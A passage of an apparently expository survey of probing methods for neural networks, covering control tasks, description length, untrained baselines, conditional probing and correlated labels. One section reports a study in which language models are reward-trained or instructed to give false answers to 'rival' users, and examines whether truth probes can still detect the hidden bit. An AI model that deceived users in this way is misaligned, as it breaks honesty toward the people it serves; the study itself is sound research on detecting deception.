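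The second and third premises are sound as long as the loss is measured on enough held-out data. The first is disputed because Pimentel and colleagues themselves argue that mutual information is uninformative about the layer if every sentence has its own state. Their argument therefore counts against using selectivity to test whether information is present. It doesn't apply when a researcher wants to know whether the information is accessible, or whether the probe needed a million adjustable numbers to find it.

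Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks themselves. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the task doesn't resemble language. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words, so choosing probes by selectivity penalizes those that resemble one. They see no reason to penalize such probes, since people also learn words partly by memorizing them.

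### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues propose to change the states instead of the labels. A *control function* c turns a layer state into something less informative, and the *gain* is the information lost in the process:

G = I(Z;h) − I(Z;c(h))

Since the control function c(h) depends only on the state h, the true gain cannot be negative. The two control functions replace each state with a vector that depends only on the word, so the gain measures how much the context adds. One uses fastText word vectors, which are learned from a large amount of text. The other, one-hot, starts with a random vector for each word and trains it together with the probe.

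Pimentel and colleagues estimated each gain as a difference between two test losses. For each loss, they trained 50 multi-layer probes with different settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. The table gives their results, in bits, for multilingual BERT. A dependency label names the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object.

| Language | Training words (parts of speech) | Parts of speech: gain over fastText | Parts of speech: gain over one-hot | Dependency labels: gain over fastText |
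|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | −0.06 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | −0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | −0.00 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
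| Turkish | 37,769 | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

For parts of speech, BERT's states improved on fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9% of the labels' entropy. Dependency labels rely more on the rest of the sentence, and for these BERT beat fastText in every language, by up to 12% in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part of speech is a poor choice for studying what a model learns from context, because the word alone nearly determines it.

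The negative numbers, including the one for Basque, are estimation errors. The measured gain equals the true gain plus the fastText probe's divergence minus the BERT probe's. In Turkish, the BERT probe's divergence must therefore be at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's, apart from sampling error. The three languages with the most training data all had positive gains, which would make sense if the BERT probes needed more examples. But Marathi also had a positive gain, with only 3,000 words. So even the best of 50 probes gives a figure that depends on how hard the layer is to learn from.

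### How different the two approaches are

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues call false. They point out that a low loss can come either from an informative state or from a probe whose predictions diverge little from the true probabilities. The distinction matters a great deal for layer profiles, because if all layers contain the same information, any difference in loss between them comes from this divergence alone.

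Zhu and Rudzicz also show that selectivity and gain are closely related. If both use cross-entropy instead of accuracy, each estimates I(Z;h) with an error equal to the difference between a divergence for the real task and one for the control, plus constants. They trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish with over 10,000 settings. The rank correlations between the two criteria were only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, although the paper reports that they "highly agree". Correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion were just as low, from 0.06 to 0.18. These results suggest that all these rankings of probes are noisy, and are not good evidence that the criteria are interchangeable.

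Their derivation treats the random labels as independent of the layer state, but in an actual control task they are not. Each label is a fixed function of the word, so a state that identifies the word also determines its label. The algebra still works if the state always identifies the word, because the information about the random labels is then constant. Even then, accuracy on random labels does not measure the probe alone.

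In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained probes to predict random word-level tags from GPT-2's states, then replaced all of GPT-2's weights with random ones and repeated the training. Control accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with hidden layers. The probes were just as capable as before, so the difference must come from the states. Selectivity therefore compares two decoding problems on the same layer, and doesn't subtract the probe's contribution to leave the layer's.

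### Description length

Hewitt and Liang had to find selective probes by trial and error. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead include the effort of learning in the score. In their setup, Alice has the layer states and their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, a label to which it assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so the total is the probe's cross-entropy loss. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the extra bits needed to give him one.

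With the *online code*, she pays indirectly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's architecture, its random starting point and the training method. Alice sends a first block of labels without any probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end. For n labels with K possible values and blocks that end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the total length is

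L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their states), with i running from 1 to S − 1

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

Suppose there are 800 sentences labelled for subject number, with blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 800. The loss per label on each new block might be as follows:

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Layer A: loss per label | Layer A: bits | Layer B: loss per label | Layer B: bits |
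|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Total | | | 210 | | 350 |

Without any probe, encoding the labels would take 800 bits. A researcher who looks only at the probes trained on 400 sentences would rate the layers equal. But the description length is shorter for layer A, because the probe needed fewer examples to learn the variable from it.

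The *variational code* includes the probe's weights in its length, which is the expected loss plus the divergence between the trained distribution over weights and one that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. A weight that can vary without harming the predictions adds little to the length, and the method removes units that add more length than they save by improving the predictions. On ELMo's first recurrent layer, Voita and Titov started with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The method cut the inputs to the three weight layers to 664, 55 and 35 units for real part-of-speech tags, compared with 824, 272 and 260 for random tags.

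The clearest case is ELMo's layer of context-free word vectors. A standard probe scored 96.3% on the random tags and only 93.7% on the real ones, since these vectors identify the word but not whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. The online code, however, was much shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302. Accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also ranked the two recurrent layers consistently, whereas their order by accuracy changed with the random seed. The first layer had the shorter code, at 96 kilobits against 115, so it ranks first by description length, as it does by accuracy here, but not by selectivity.

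Description length has arbitrary elements too. The variational code depends on the distribution that Alice and Bob choose in advance, and the online code depends on the amount of data. If the example above had another 7,200 sentences at 0.1 bits each for both layers, the totals would be 930 and 1,070 bits, and layer B's code would be 15% longer than layer A's instead of 67%.

### Accuracy and complexity on separate axes

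Any single score has to set how much accuracy counts relative to complexity. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues avoid this by reporting both. They train many probes on each representation, plot accuracy against complexity, and keep only the probes for which no other is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form the *Pareto frontier*. The researchers summarize this frontier by the area under it, called the hypervolume, but recommend showing the full curve as well.

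They measure the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For other probes, they shuffle the training labels and measure how many of them a probe of the same design can fit. Unlike in a control task, each occurrence of a word gets its own random label, and the score is accuracy on the training set. This test therefore measures the kind of capacity that Cover counted.

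In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors gave higher part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every nuclear norm. Researchers who cared only about simple probes would have to conclude that arbitrary word codes represent grammar better than BERT does. Part of speech produces this result because a word's identity is nearly enough to predict it, and one-hot vectors provide that identity in the simplest possible form.

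Pimentel and colleagues therefore turned to full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the word that each word in the sentence depends on. In English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT was also ahead in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi its 0.25 was slightly below fastText's 0.27.

### Which measure answers which question

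| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Does the layer contain information about the variable? | Held-out loss of the best available probe |
| Could this probe have reached its accuracy by memorizing words? | Accuracy on a control task, or selectivity |
| What does the layer add to the word alone? | Gain over a control function |
| How much data or how complex a probe does it take to learn the variable from this layer? | Description length |
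| Is one representation better at every level of probe complexity? | Accuracy–complexity frontier |
| Is the difference between two probes larger than chance? | A paired test, such as McNemar's |

Description length comes closest to what most people mean by "easy to extract". V-information also limits the probe, but it is defined by the best probe in a family, regardless of how many examples it takes to find that probe. Selectivity has the narrowest use, because a control task tests only for the shortcut its random labels are based on. Word identity is the obvious shortcut for parts of speech, but for other variables the researcher has to work out what else a probe could use.

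### A control built around position

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted control tasks in this way. They had two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, solve problems from 25 tasks by writing out their reasoning. They then inserted the state at each token of the reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They called a state *recovering* if the model then gave the correct answer. On average, 17% of states were recovering for LLaMA and 28% for Qwen. Linear probes had to predict from a state alone whether it was recovering.

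Thousands of these states come from the same few hundred problems, and states from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. A random split would put parts of the same chain in both sets, so Mehrafarin and Konstas split the data by question. Another shortcut survives that split. Earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far into the reasoning a state comes from. They tested for this with two sets of control labels:

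- The *origin control* gives all states at the same position one random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing positions.
- The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe can succeed only by learning how often each position recovers the answer.

At layer 29 of LLaMA, the real probes had a mean AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.615 for the origin control and 0.552 for the within-position control. At layer 25 of Qwen, the figures were 0.796, 0.599 and 0.532. On average, position therefore explains only a small part of the result. The one clear exception was a task about judging causes, on which Qwen's probe scored 0.524, slightly below its origin control.

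These controls rule out position as the main explanation, but not every shortcut. A probe could still beat both controls by recognizing the token if states at certain tokens, such as the result of a calculation, recover the answer more often than states at other tokens.

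## Untrained networks, input features and correlated labels

Even a probe too simple to memorize its training examples can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. The architecture may make a variable easier to decode before training, or the variable may already be decodable from the input. The probe may also be decoding a different variable that is correlated with the intended one.

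### What random weights can do

Alain and Bengio probed a small digit classifier, with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, before training it. Although the weights were random, probe error on test images fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with the biggest drop at the first ReLU.

A random ReLU layer can increase what a linear probe can extract, whereas a linear layer never can. Suppose a unit receives two bits, a and b, and computes h = relu(0.7a + 0.4b − 0.5). For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), it outputs 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. If a residual connection keeps a and b in the state next to h, a linear probe can compute 2a + b − 5h, which equals a XOR b in all four cases. No linear probe could do this from a and b alone. The weights are not specific to XOR, and almost any others would work as long as the ReLU outputs zero for some of the inputs but not all. A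 wide random layer contains hundreds of such units, and fitting the probe selects a useful combination of them.

Untrained language models give similar results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and averaged the hidden states over each sentence's tokens. A simple probe still predicted sentiment better than chance, probably because a random network gives every word its own vector, so the average carries traces of words like "terrible". The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistics found voxels that predicted the emotions in the pictures.

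It therefore matters whether the researcher also randomizes the word vectors. *No Training Required* (2019) tested random sentence encoders with both pretrained and random word vectors. The best result with pretrained vectors beat the best with random ones by 9.3 points on one sentiment task and 5.7 points on classifying questions, but by only 0.9 points on recognizing paraphrases. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. Comparing the trained ELMo with this model measures what training the upper layers added. Measuring the effect of all the training requires a fully random model as the baseline. Voita and Titov report that description length differs greatly between trained and random models, although accuracy on random ones is often surprisingly high.

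### A signal that was already in the scans

*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) compared three networks with the same architecture on brain scans. One had been trained on about 41,000 brain scans, another had been trained on CT scans, and the third was untrained, with random weights. Linear probes predicted which of six research centres had scanned each of 546 people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes at the last stage scored 0.948 for the network trained on brain scans, 0.926 for the one trained on CT scans and 0.956 for the untrained one. A probe on the image itself, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 values, scored 0.95. Centres use different scanners and settings, and the resulting differences are visible even in a very coarse image.

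The score rose with depth from about 0.70 to about 0.95 in both the untrained network and the one trained on brain scans, so a rise alone is not evidence of learning. Width may explain part of the rise, since the probes received 48 numbers at the first stage and 768 at the last. On scans from a second group of centres, the score was flat or fell slightly after the middle stage.

For age, by contrast, the shrunken image explained only 7% of the variance, while the middle stage explained 36% to 43% across the three networks. The samples differed in size, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that this architecture makes age easier to decode even with random weights. Without testing the untrained network, a researcher would probably have credited the improvement to training.

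Rahbar also tested whether pretraining helped networks predict age, sex or autism diagnosis. On a single split of the data, a pretrained network beat the untrained one by at least 0.05 in five of 30 comparisons. With results averaged over 50 splits, a pretrained network did so in only one comparison, while the untrained network led by that much in nine. But all three networks predicted these variables weakly, so Rahbar could not show that the comparison would have detected a real benefit.

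### Using an untrained network as a baseline

The untrained network needs the same inputs, pooling, token positions and type of probe as the trained one, and its probe has to work properly. In *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019) used linear regression to predict simple image properties, such as the share of cyan pixels, from an early layer of Inception v3. The mean squared error was about 200,000 with random weights and 0.070 after training. They concluded that training makes such properties linearly decodable.

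But a share of pixels is between 0 and 1, so always guessing the average would give an error of at most 0.25. An error of 200,000 means the regression failed badly on new images, perhaps because of the scale of the activations, and we can learn very little from it about what the random layer contains. Graziani and colleagues' other baseline is more informative. They trained a copy of the network on completely random labels, so it could not have learned the real classes. Orange was markedly harder to decode from this copy than from the normally trained network, but there was no significant difference for green. Learning the real classes therefore seems to make orange easier to decode, but not green.

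One random network may also be unusually good or bad. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing the trained network against several random ones. If it beats all B of them, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05. The paper also suggests less drastic baselines, such as randomizing a single block or using a checkpoint from partway through training. These can help show where or when the network acquired the information.

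If probes of a trained and an untrained network both reach 95% accuracy, that accuracy is not evidence of learning. The trained network may still have learned something, because the two probes may succeed for different reasons. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) compared pretrained and randomly initialized language models on 17 datasets, before and after removing test examples with artifacts that make the answers easier to guess. On 11 of the datasets, removing these examples reduced accuracy proportionally more for the random models. On such data, comparing the models only on the original test set would understate what pretraining added.

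### What a layer adds to the input

A variable that a linear probe can read from the word vectors will usually be readable in later layers too, especially in a model with residual connections. The simplest correction, which Pimentel and colleagues' gain also uses, is to subtract the score of a probe on a baseline B, such as the word vector, from the score on the layer state h:

Perf(h) − Perf(B)

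This can hide what the layer contributes. Suppose a variable has four equally common values, each identified by two bits, and B contains only the first bit and h only the second. Each probe extracts 1 bit, so the difference is zero, even though the layer contains the bit that the baseline lacks.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes:

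Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

The first probe receives B and h joined into one long vector. The second receives B and a vector of zeros, which keeps the input the same length. In the four-value example, the first probe extracts 2 bits and the second extracts 1, so the layer adds 1 bit. If performance is the negative cross-entropy loss, the result estimates *conditional V-information*:

I_V(h → Z | B) = H_V(Z|B) − H_V(Z|B, h)

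Its true value is never negative, because the probe can always give h zero weight.

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to RoBERTa, a twelve-layer relative of BERT, with linear softmax probes and its word-level embedding layer as the baseline. The values below, in bits, follow from the losses they report:

| Layer | Part of speech: simple difference | Part of speech: conditional | Dependency label: simple difference | Dependency label: conditional |
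|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.641 | 0.703 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.841 | 0.873 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.835 | 0.868 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.722 | 0.784 |

Between layers 4 and 12, the simple difference for part of speech falls by 20%, but the conditional measure falls by only 3%. Information that the word alone already reveals accounts for most of what becomes less accessible, while information from the context remains. The simple difference alone would suggest that the later layers discard grammar. Conditioning reduces the decline only slightly for dependency labels and has almost no effect for sentiment, where both measures fall by more than half between layers 7 and 12.

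The method also helps compare ELMo's two recurrent layers, which rank differently by accuracy and by selectivity. On part of speech, the first layer leads by 0.04 bits (0.20 against 0.16) in the simple difference and still leads by 0.02 bits (0.22 against 0.20) after conditioning on the word vectors. So about half of its lead came from easier access to the word itself, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected.

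Conditioning on a word's own vector does not remove the influence of its neighbours. Even an untrained network that mixes nearby tokens could add information about part of speech, since "the" often comes before a noun. A positive result shows that the layer has information about part of speech that the word vector lacks, but researchers still need to compare it with an untrained network to find out whether training was necessary.

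### When the label has a companion

Suppose researchers collect sentences, and in 90% of them the subject and the noun nearest to the verb have the same grammatical number. Let Z be the number of the subject and U the number of the nearest noun, with singular and plural equally common for both. Suppose also that the layer state at the verb contains only U. A probe for Z then learns to output U, and its accuracy is 90%.

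Testing on held-out sentences won't expose the problem, because they contain the same correlation. A simpler probe won't expose it either, since a single weight is enough. As in the earlier example with 90% certainty, the layer does contain 0.53 bits of information about Z, so subject number is present and accessible. But this doesn't show that the layer distinguishes the subject from other nouns.

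Sentences such as "The letters from the bank arrive", where U and Z differ, reveal the difference. The table gives the accuracy of probes fitted on plenty of the original data:

| Test sentences | Layer contains only U | Layer contains Z |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 90% | 100% |
| U and Z agree | 100% | 100% |
| U and Z differ | 0% | 100% |
| All four combinations equally common | 50% | 100% |

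A *crossed* dataset, like the one in the last row, includes every combination of the two variables. If the combinations are equally common, U carries no information about Z. Hermann and Lampinen's generated images follow the same principle.

It is best to fit the probe on crossed data as well as test it there. Suppose a layer holds two activations, z and 2u, where z is the subject's number and u is the correlated label, each coded +1 for plural and −1 for singular. If z and u always agree in the training data, every training state is (1, 2) or (−1, −2), and logistic regression with the usual penalty on the squared weights gives the activations weights in the ratio 1 to 2. For a sentence with z = 1 and u = −1, the score is then proportional to 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, so the probe predicts "singular" although the subject is plural. It is wrong on every sentence where z and u differ, even though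 the first activation always gives the correct answer. A probe fitted on crossed data would use that activation.

When researchers cannot construct new examples, they can use conditional probing with U as the baseline. A layer that contains only U then adds nothing to the baseline. The method still requires some examples where the variables differ, and at 90% agreement they differ in only about 100 of every 1,000.

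Such correlations affect Rahbar's study too, because each centre recruited its own participants. A probe for the centre could be detecting participants' ages, for example. Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the network's states, and 95% to 99.8% of the score remained. This doesn't rule out the effects of unrecorded differences, such as how much people moved in the scanner. Rahbar cites Yamashita and colleagues for a crossed design, in which the same people travelled to several sites for scans.

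Researchers can also hold out the companion variable instead of balancing it. In Reblitz-Richardson's harder pairs of moral sentences, a single word often marks the difference, and a classifier that only counted words reached 63%. Reblitz-Richardson therefore fitted probes on three types of sentence and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of these words. The probes transferred, so they must have relied on more than the particular words.

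### "The Truth Was Never Gone"

Some researchers hope to detect lying in language models with probes for truth or deception. In several studies, such probes scored below chance after the model was trained further or given different prompts, which could suggest that it had learned to hide the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the data used to fit the probe can also cause below-chance scores.

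In the experiment, the system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite bit. It answers with one of two letters, and the letter that stands for 1 changes from trial to trial.

Jayabahu trained some models with rewards and instructed others to deceive rivals. In the original reward scheme, a model received +1 for a true answer to an ally and −1 for a false one, and +1.5 for a false answer to a rival and −2 for a true one. Each run had 1,000 games. Logistic-regression probes took as input the model's state at the last token of the prompt, before it answered.

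With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe fitted only on ally games gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. With a rival, the two labels are always opposite. If the probe's AUROC for truth on rival games is A, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 − A, because swapping the two classes reverses every comparison. An AUROC near zero therefore means that the ranking is reversed, not that the information is lost.

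Jayabahu compared probes fitted on ally games with probes fitted on both kinds, testing them on the same held-out rival games. At the final layer, the AUROCs for truth were:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on allies | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained, three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
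| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gives rivals a constant answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, gives rivals a constant answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the reward-trained Gemma model, the probe fitted on both kinds of game reached 1.000 by layer 4 of 42 and stayed there. The ally probe did well up to about layer 16, then declined and reversed. To a researcher with only the ally probe, the model would have seemed to lose or invert the truth in its later layers, although another linear probe could still decode it perfectly. The last two models in the table learned to give every rival the same bit, but their ally probes did not reverse, so aliasing allows a reversal without guaranteeing one.

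At the final layer, the cosine between the two probes' directions was between 0.53 and 0.59 in four reward-trained models, so the second probe was not just the first with its sign flipped, which would give −1. The truth is also the XOR of the prescribed answer and the user's role, so a linear probe could not have computed it from those two variables alone.

Jayabahu acknowledges that the comparison is flawed because the probes fitted on both kinds of game had 700 training examples, while the ally probes had about 350. The results show that the true bit remained linearly decodable, but without a run at equal size, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. More ally games alone could not have settled which of the two labels the probe was meant to track.

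### Frozen and refitted probes

A probe can be perfectly accurate on new ally games and still be subject to this ambiguity. Jayabahu gave an instructed Llama-3.1-8B 15 wordings of the order to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights. Ally probes refitted for each wording had AUROCs on rival games ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted on one reference wording then frozen, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. For one wording, both probes were perfectly accurate on held-out ally games, but on the same rival games the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Most of the apparent differences between wordings therefore came from refitting.

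A frozen probe can mislead as well. In another version of the game, the model had to infer the bit from two quantities and a rule, for example that the bit is 1 if queue P holds fewer items than queue Q. On the reward-trained Gemma model, a probe fitted on the original game and then frozen fell to 0.282, while a probe refitted on the new game reached 1.000 by layer 24. A frozen probe tests only whether the same direction works in a new context, so a refitted probe is needed to test whether any linear direction does.

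The results for the inferred bit are also evidence that the probes did not merely find a copy of the number in the prompt. In an instructed Gemma model, probes fitted on both kinds of game stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. At layers 8 and 16, other probes could already decode which quantity was larger and which way the rule ran. The bit is the XOR of these two facts, so a linear probe could not compute it from them. When Jayabahu fitted probes only on games with the "more than" rule, the larger quantity alone determined the bit, and the probes scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20 when the rule was reversed. Probes fitted on games with both rules and two puzzle templates scored 0.93 to 0.98 on two other templates from layer 28 onward.

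However, no model in these tests reliably deceived rivals about an inferred bit, and three attempts to train one to do so failed. The main result therefore concerns a stated fact in a simple game with one-letter answers. Jayabahu does not claim that the same ambiguity explains the low scores in earlier studies. The closest parallel is that probes fitted on affirmative statements ranked negated ones in reverse in Llama's early layers.

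### Steering with the two directions

Jayabahu also tested whether the probes' directions affect the model's answers by adding a multiple of each direction to the layer state during the game. Without steering, the instructed Gemma model truthfully answered about 42% of rival games whose true bit was 1. Steering at layer 32 with the ally probe's direction moved this share to between 16% and 93%, depending on the sign and size of the addition, while the direction fitted on both kinds of game moved it only to between 37% and 52%. In the reward-trained Gemma model, this second direction produced at most two truthful answers in 1,000, even when the addition was larger than the typical state.

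The direction that decoded the truth better thus had less influence on behaviour. This doesn't prove that the model ignores the truth, because each steering test added the same vector in every game, which can push the model toward answering 1 whatever the true bit is. A change in truthful answers may therefore reflect a bias toward one answer. Jayabahu also removed the direction fitted on both kinds of game from the reward-trained model's states, and the model's answers did not change. But a new probe could still decode the bit perfectly, so this test doesn't show whether the model uses the truth either.

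### Baselines for a single result

A subject-number probe that scores 95% at layer 12 needs two comparisons. The first is with the same architecture under several random initialisations, once with random word vectors and once with the trained ones. The second is with a probe on the subject's word vector alone, followed by conditional probing to measure what layer 12 adds. Neither comparison deals with correlated labels, because an untrained network could score 50% and the trained one 95% if the trained network had learned to encode the number of the nearest noun. Ruling that out requires sentences in which the subject's number and the nearest noun's number vary independently, in both the probe's training data and its test data.

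If the result is supposed to hold in other contexts, such as questions or another language, the researcher should report results for both a frozen probe and a refitted one. If only the frozen probe fails, subject number is still linearly decodable in the new context. If both fail, the cause could still be a change of format or too little data. Belinkov notes that some studies also train a model to predict the variable directly from the input, to estimate the highest score one could expect. A low score for the refitted probe means much less if that model also does badly.

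## Information that is present but not used

A network may not use subject number even when a linear probe can read it from layer 12 and the probe's accuracy doesn't come from memorized words, the architecture or a correlated label.

### What it means to use information

A network *uses* the information a layer holds about a variable if changing only that information would change the network's output or its later computation. Researchers can establish from recorded states whether information is present and accessible, because both depend on how states vary with the input. They can't establish use from recordings alone, because it depends on what would happen if a state were different.

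Consider a layer with two numbers. The first, u, is +1 if the subject of the sentence is plural and −1 if it is singular. The second, v, is +1 if the subject is a living thing and −1 if it is not. The rest of the network outputs "arrive" if u is above zero and "arrives" otherwise.

| Subject | u | v | Output | Output after v changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| letters | +1 | −1 | arrive | arrive |
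| guests | +1 | +1 | arrive | arrive |
| letter | −1 | −1 | arrives | arrives |
| guest | −1 | +1 | arrives | arrives |

If the four kinds of sentence are equally common, the layer contains 1 bit of information about whether the subject is alive. A linear probe with a weight of 1 on v and 0 on u classifies every sentence correctly, and it can learn these weights from very few examples. On every measure in the previous sections, v does as well as u. But replacing v with its opposite, zero or a million doesn't change the output in any of the four cases.

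Even a probe that predicts the network's behaviour may be decoding information the network does not use. Suppose the output depends only on the sign of u, and v has the same sign as u in 90% of sentences. The sign of v then predicts the output 90% of the time, although v has no effect on it.

The definition refers to information, and a layer may hold several copies of the same information. Suppose that the layer also contains w, a copy of u, and that the network outputs "arrive" if 2u + w is above zero. Reversing w alone never changes the output, because u outweighs it, even though the network uses subject number. Whether information counts as used also depends on which inputs and outputs the researcher considers. For example, the same network might use v when it chooses between "who" and "which".

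### Why training leaves unused information in place

For a weight a that helps to compute v, the chain rule gives the gradient that training follows:

∂loss/∂a = ∂loss/∂v × ∂v/∂a

If the output does not depend on v, the first factor is zero, so the loss does not cause training to change a. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, could slowly remove v if the weights that produce it did nothing else, but those weights will often help to compute other things too.

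Residual connections then carry v forward until some layer cancels it. That layer would first have to compute v, and training would favor this only if v interfered with something else. The injectivity theorem gives a more general reason to expect unused information, because a language model can hardly use every property of the prompt that its last state determines.

### Training tasks that cannot reward a property

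*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether networks encode a property that cannot help them with their task. The task was natural language inference, which means classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The data came from MultiNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs.

They built *control datasets* by keeping only the pairs in which both sentences had the same value of a property. One had 69,652 training pairs with every main verb in the past tense, another had 102,452 pairs with singular subjects, and a third had 43,178 pairs with singular objects. Because the property never varies within a control dataset, it cannot help a network tell the three answers apart. They trained the same networks on these datasets and, for comparison, on equally large samples of ordinary pairs. They then froze all the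 networks and trained probes with one hidden layer of 200 units on Conneau and colleagues' probing data, where both values of each property are equally common.

The simplest network added up the vectors of a sentence's words. The others ran a recurrent network over the sentence in both directions and then averaged its states, took the maximum of each activation or kept the last state. The table gives probe accuracy in percent, with chance at 50:

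| Network | Tense: ordinary | Tense: past only | Subject: ordinary | Subject: singular only | Object: ordinary | Object: singular only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| Recurrent, average | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Recurrent, maximum | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| Recurrent, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

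The largest drop is 2.6 points, and in two of the twelve comparisons the control network scores higher. The 82.8% is not evidence that the network relies on tense, because its training could not have rewarded that strategy.

The past-tense control set probably includes some present-tense sentences, because Ravichander and colleagues sorted sentences with grammatical rules that agreed with Conneau and colleagues' labels only 88% to 89% of the time. The nearly equal results also do not show that the ordinary networks ignored tense, since nobody knows how much ordinary inference depends on it. Ravichander and colleagues point out that no one has a reliable list of what such a task requires.

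A network can use a property even when that property cannot help with the task. If v equals +1 in every training example, a weight on v acts like a constant, and training may well give it a nonzero value. The network's output would then change if someone changed v. The control datasets therefore show that a network can encode a property without benefiting from doing so, but testing whether the property affects the output requires changing the property.

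Much of the information was in the networks before they were trained on the task. They started from GloVe vectors, which encode a lot of grammar because they are computed from word statistics in a large body of text. Ravichander and colleagues retrained the networks on all of MultiNLI, starting from random vectors in place of GloVe. For the averaging network, probe accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for tense, from 76.5% to 67.7% for subject number and from 72.3% to 63.9% for object number. About two thirds of the margin above chance for tense therefore depended on the pretrained vectors.

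The remaining accuracy was above chance, and it didn't depend on whether the property could help with the task. With random starting vectors, the averaging network reached 63.8% on tense after ordinary training and 63.1% after past-tense training. For subject number, the control network scored slightly higher, at 69.1% against 68.5%.

In natural text, tense may be tied to something the task does reward. Ravichander and colleagues therefore invented a task without such ties. The two "sentences" were strings of the letters a and b, up to 30 letters long, and the second followed from the first if both began with the same letter. The probed property was whether a string contained the letter c, which they inserted after the first letter according to one of four rules:

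- **Noise:** into a random half of all strings.
- **Uncorrelated:** into every first string that begins with a.
- **Partial:** into every string that begins with a, whether first or second in its pair.
- **Full:** into both strings whenever the second follows from the first.

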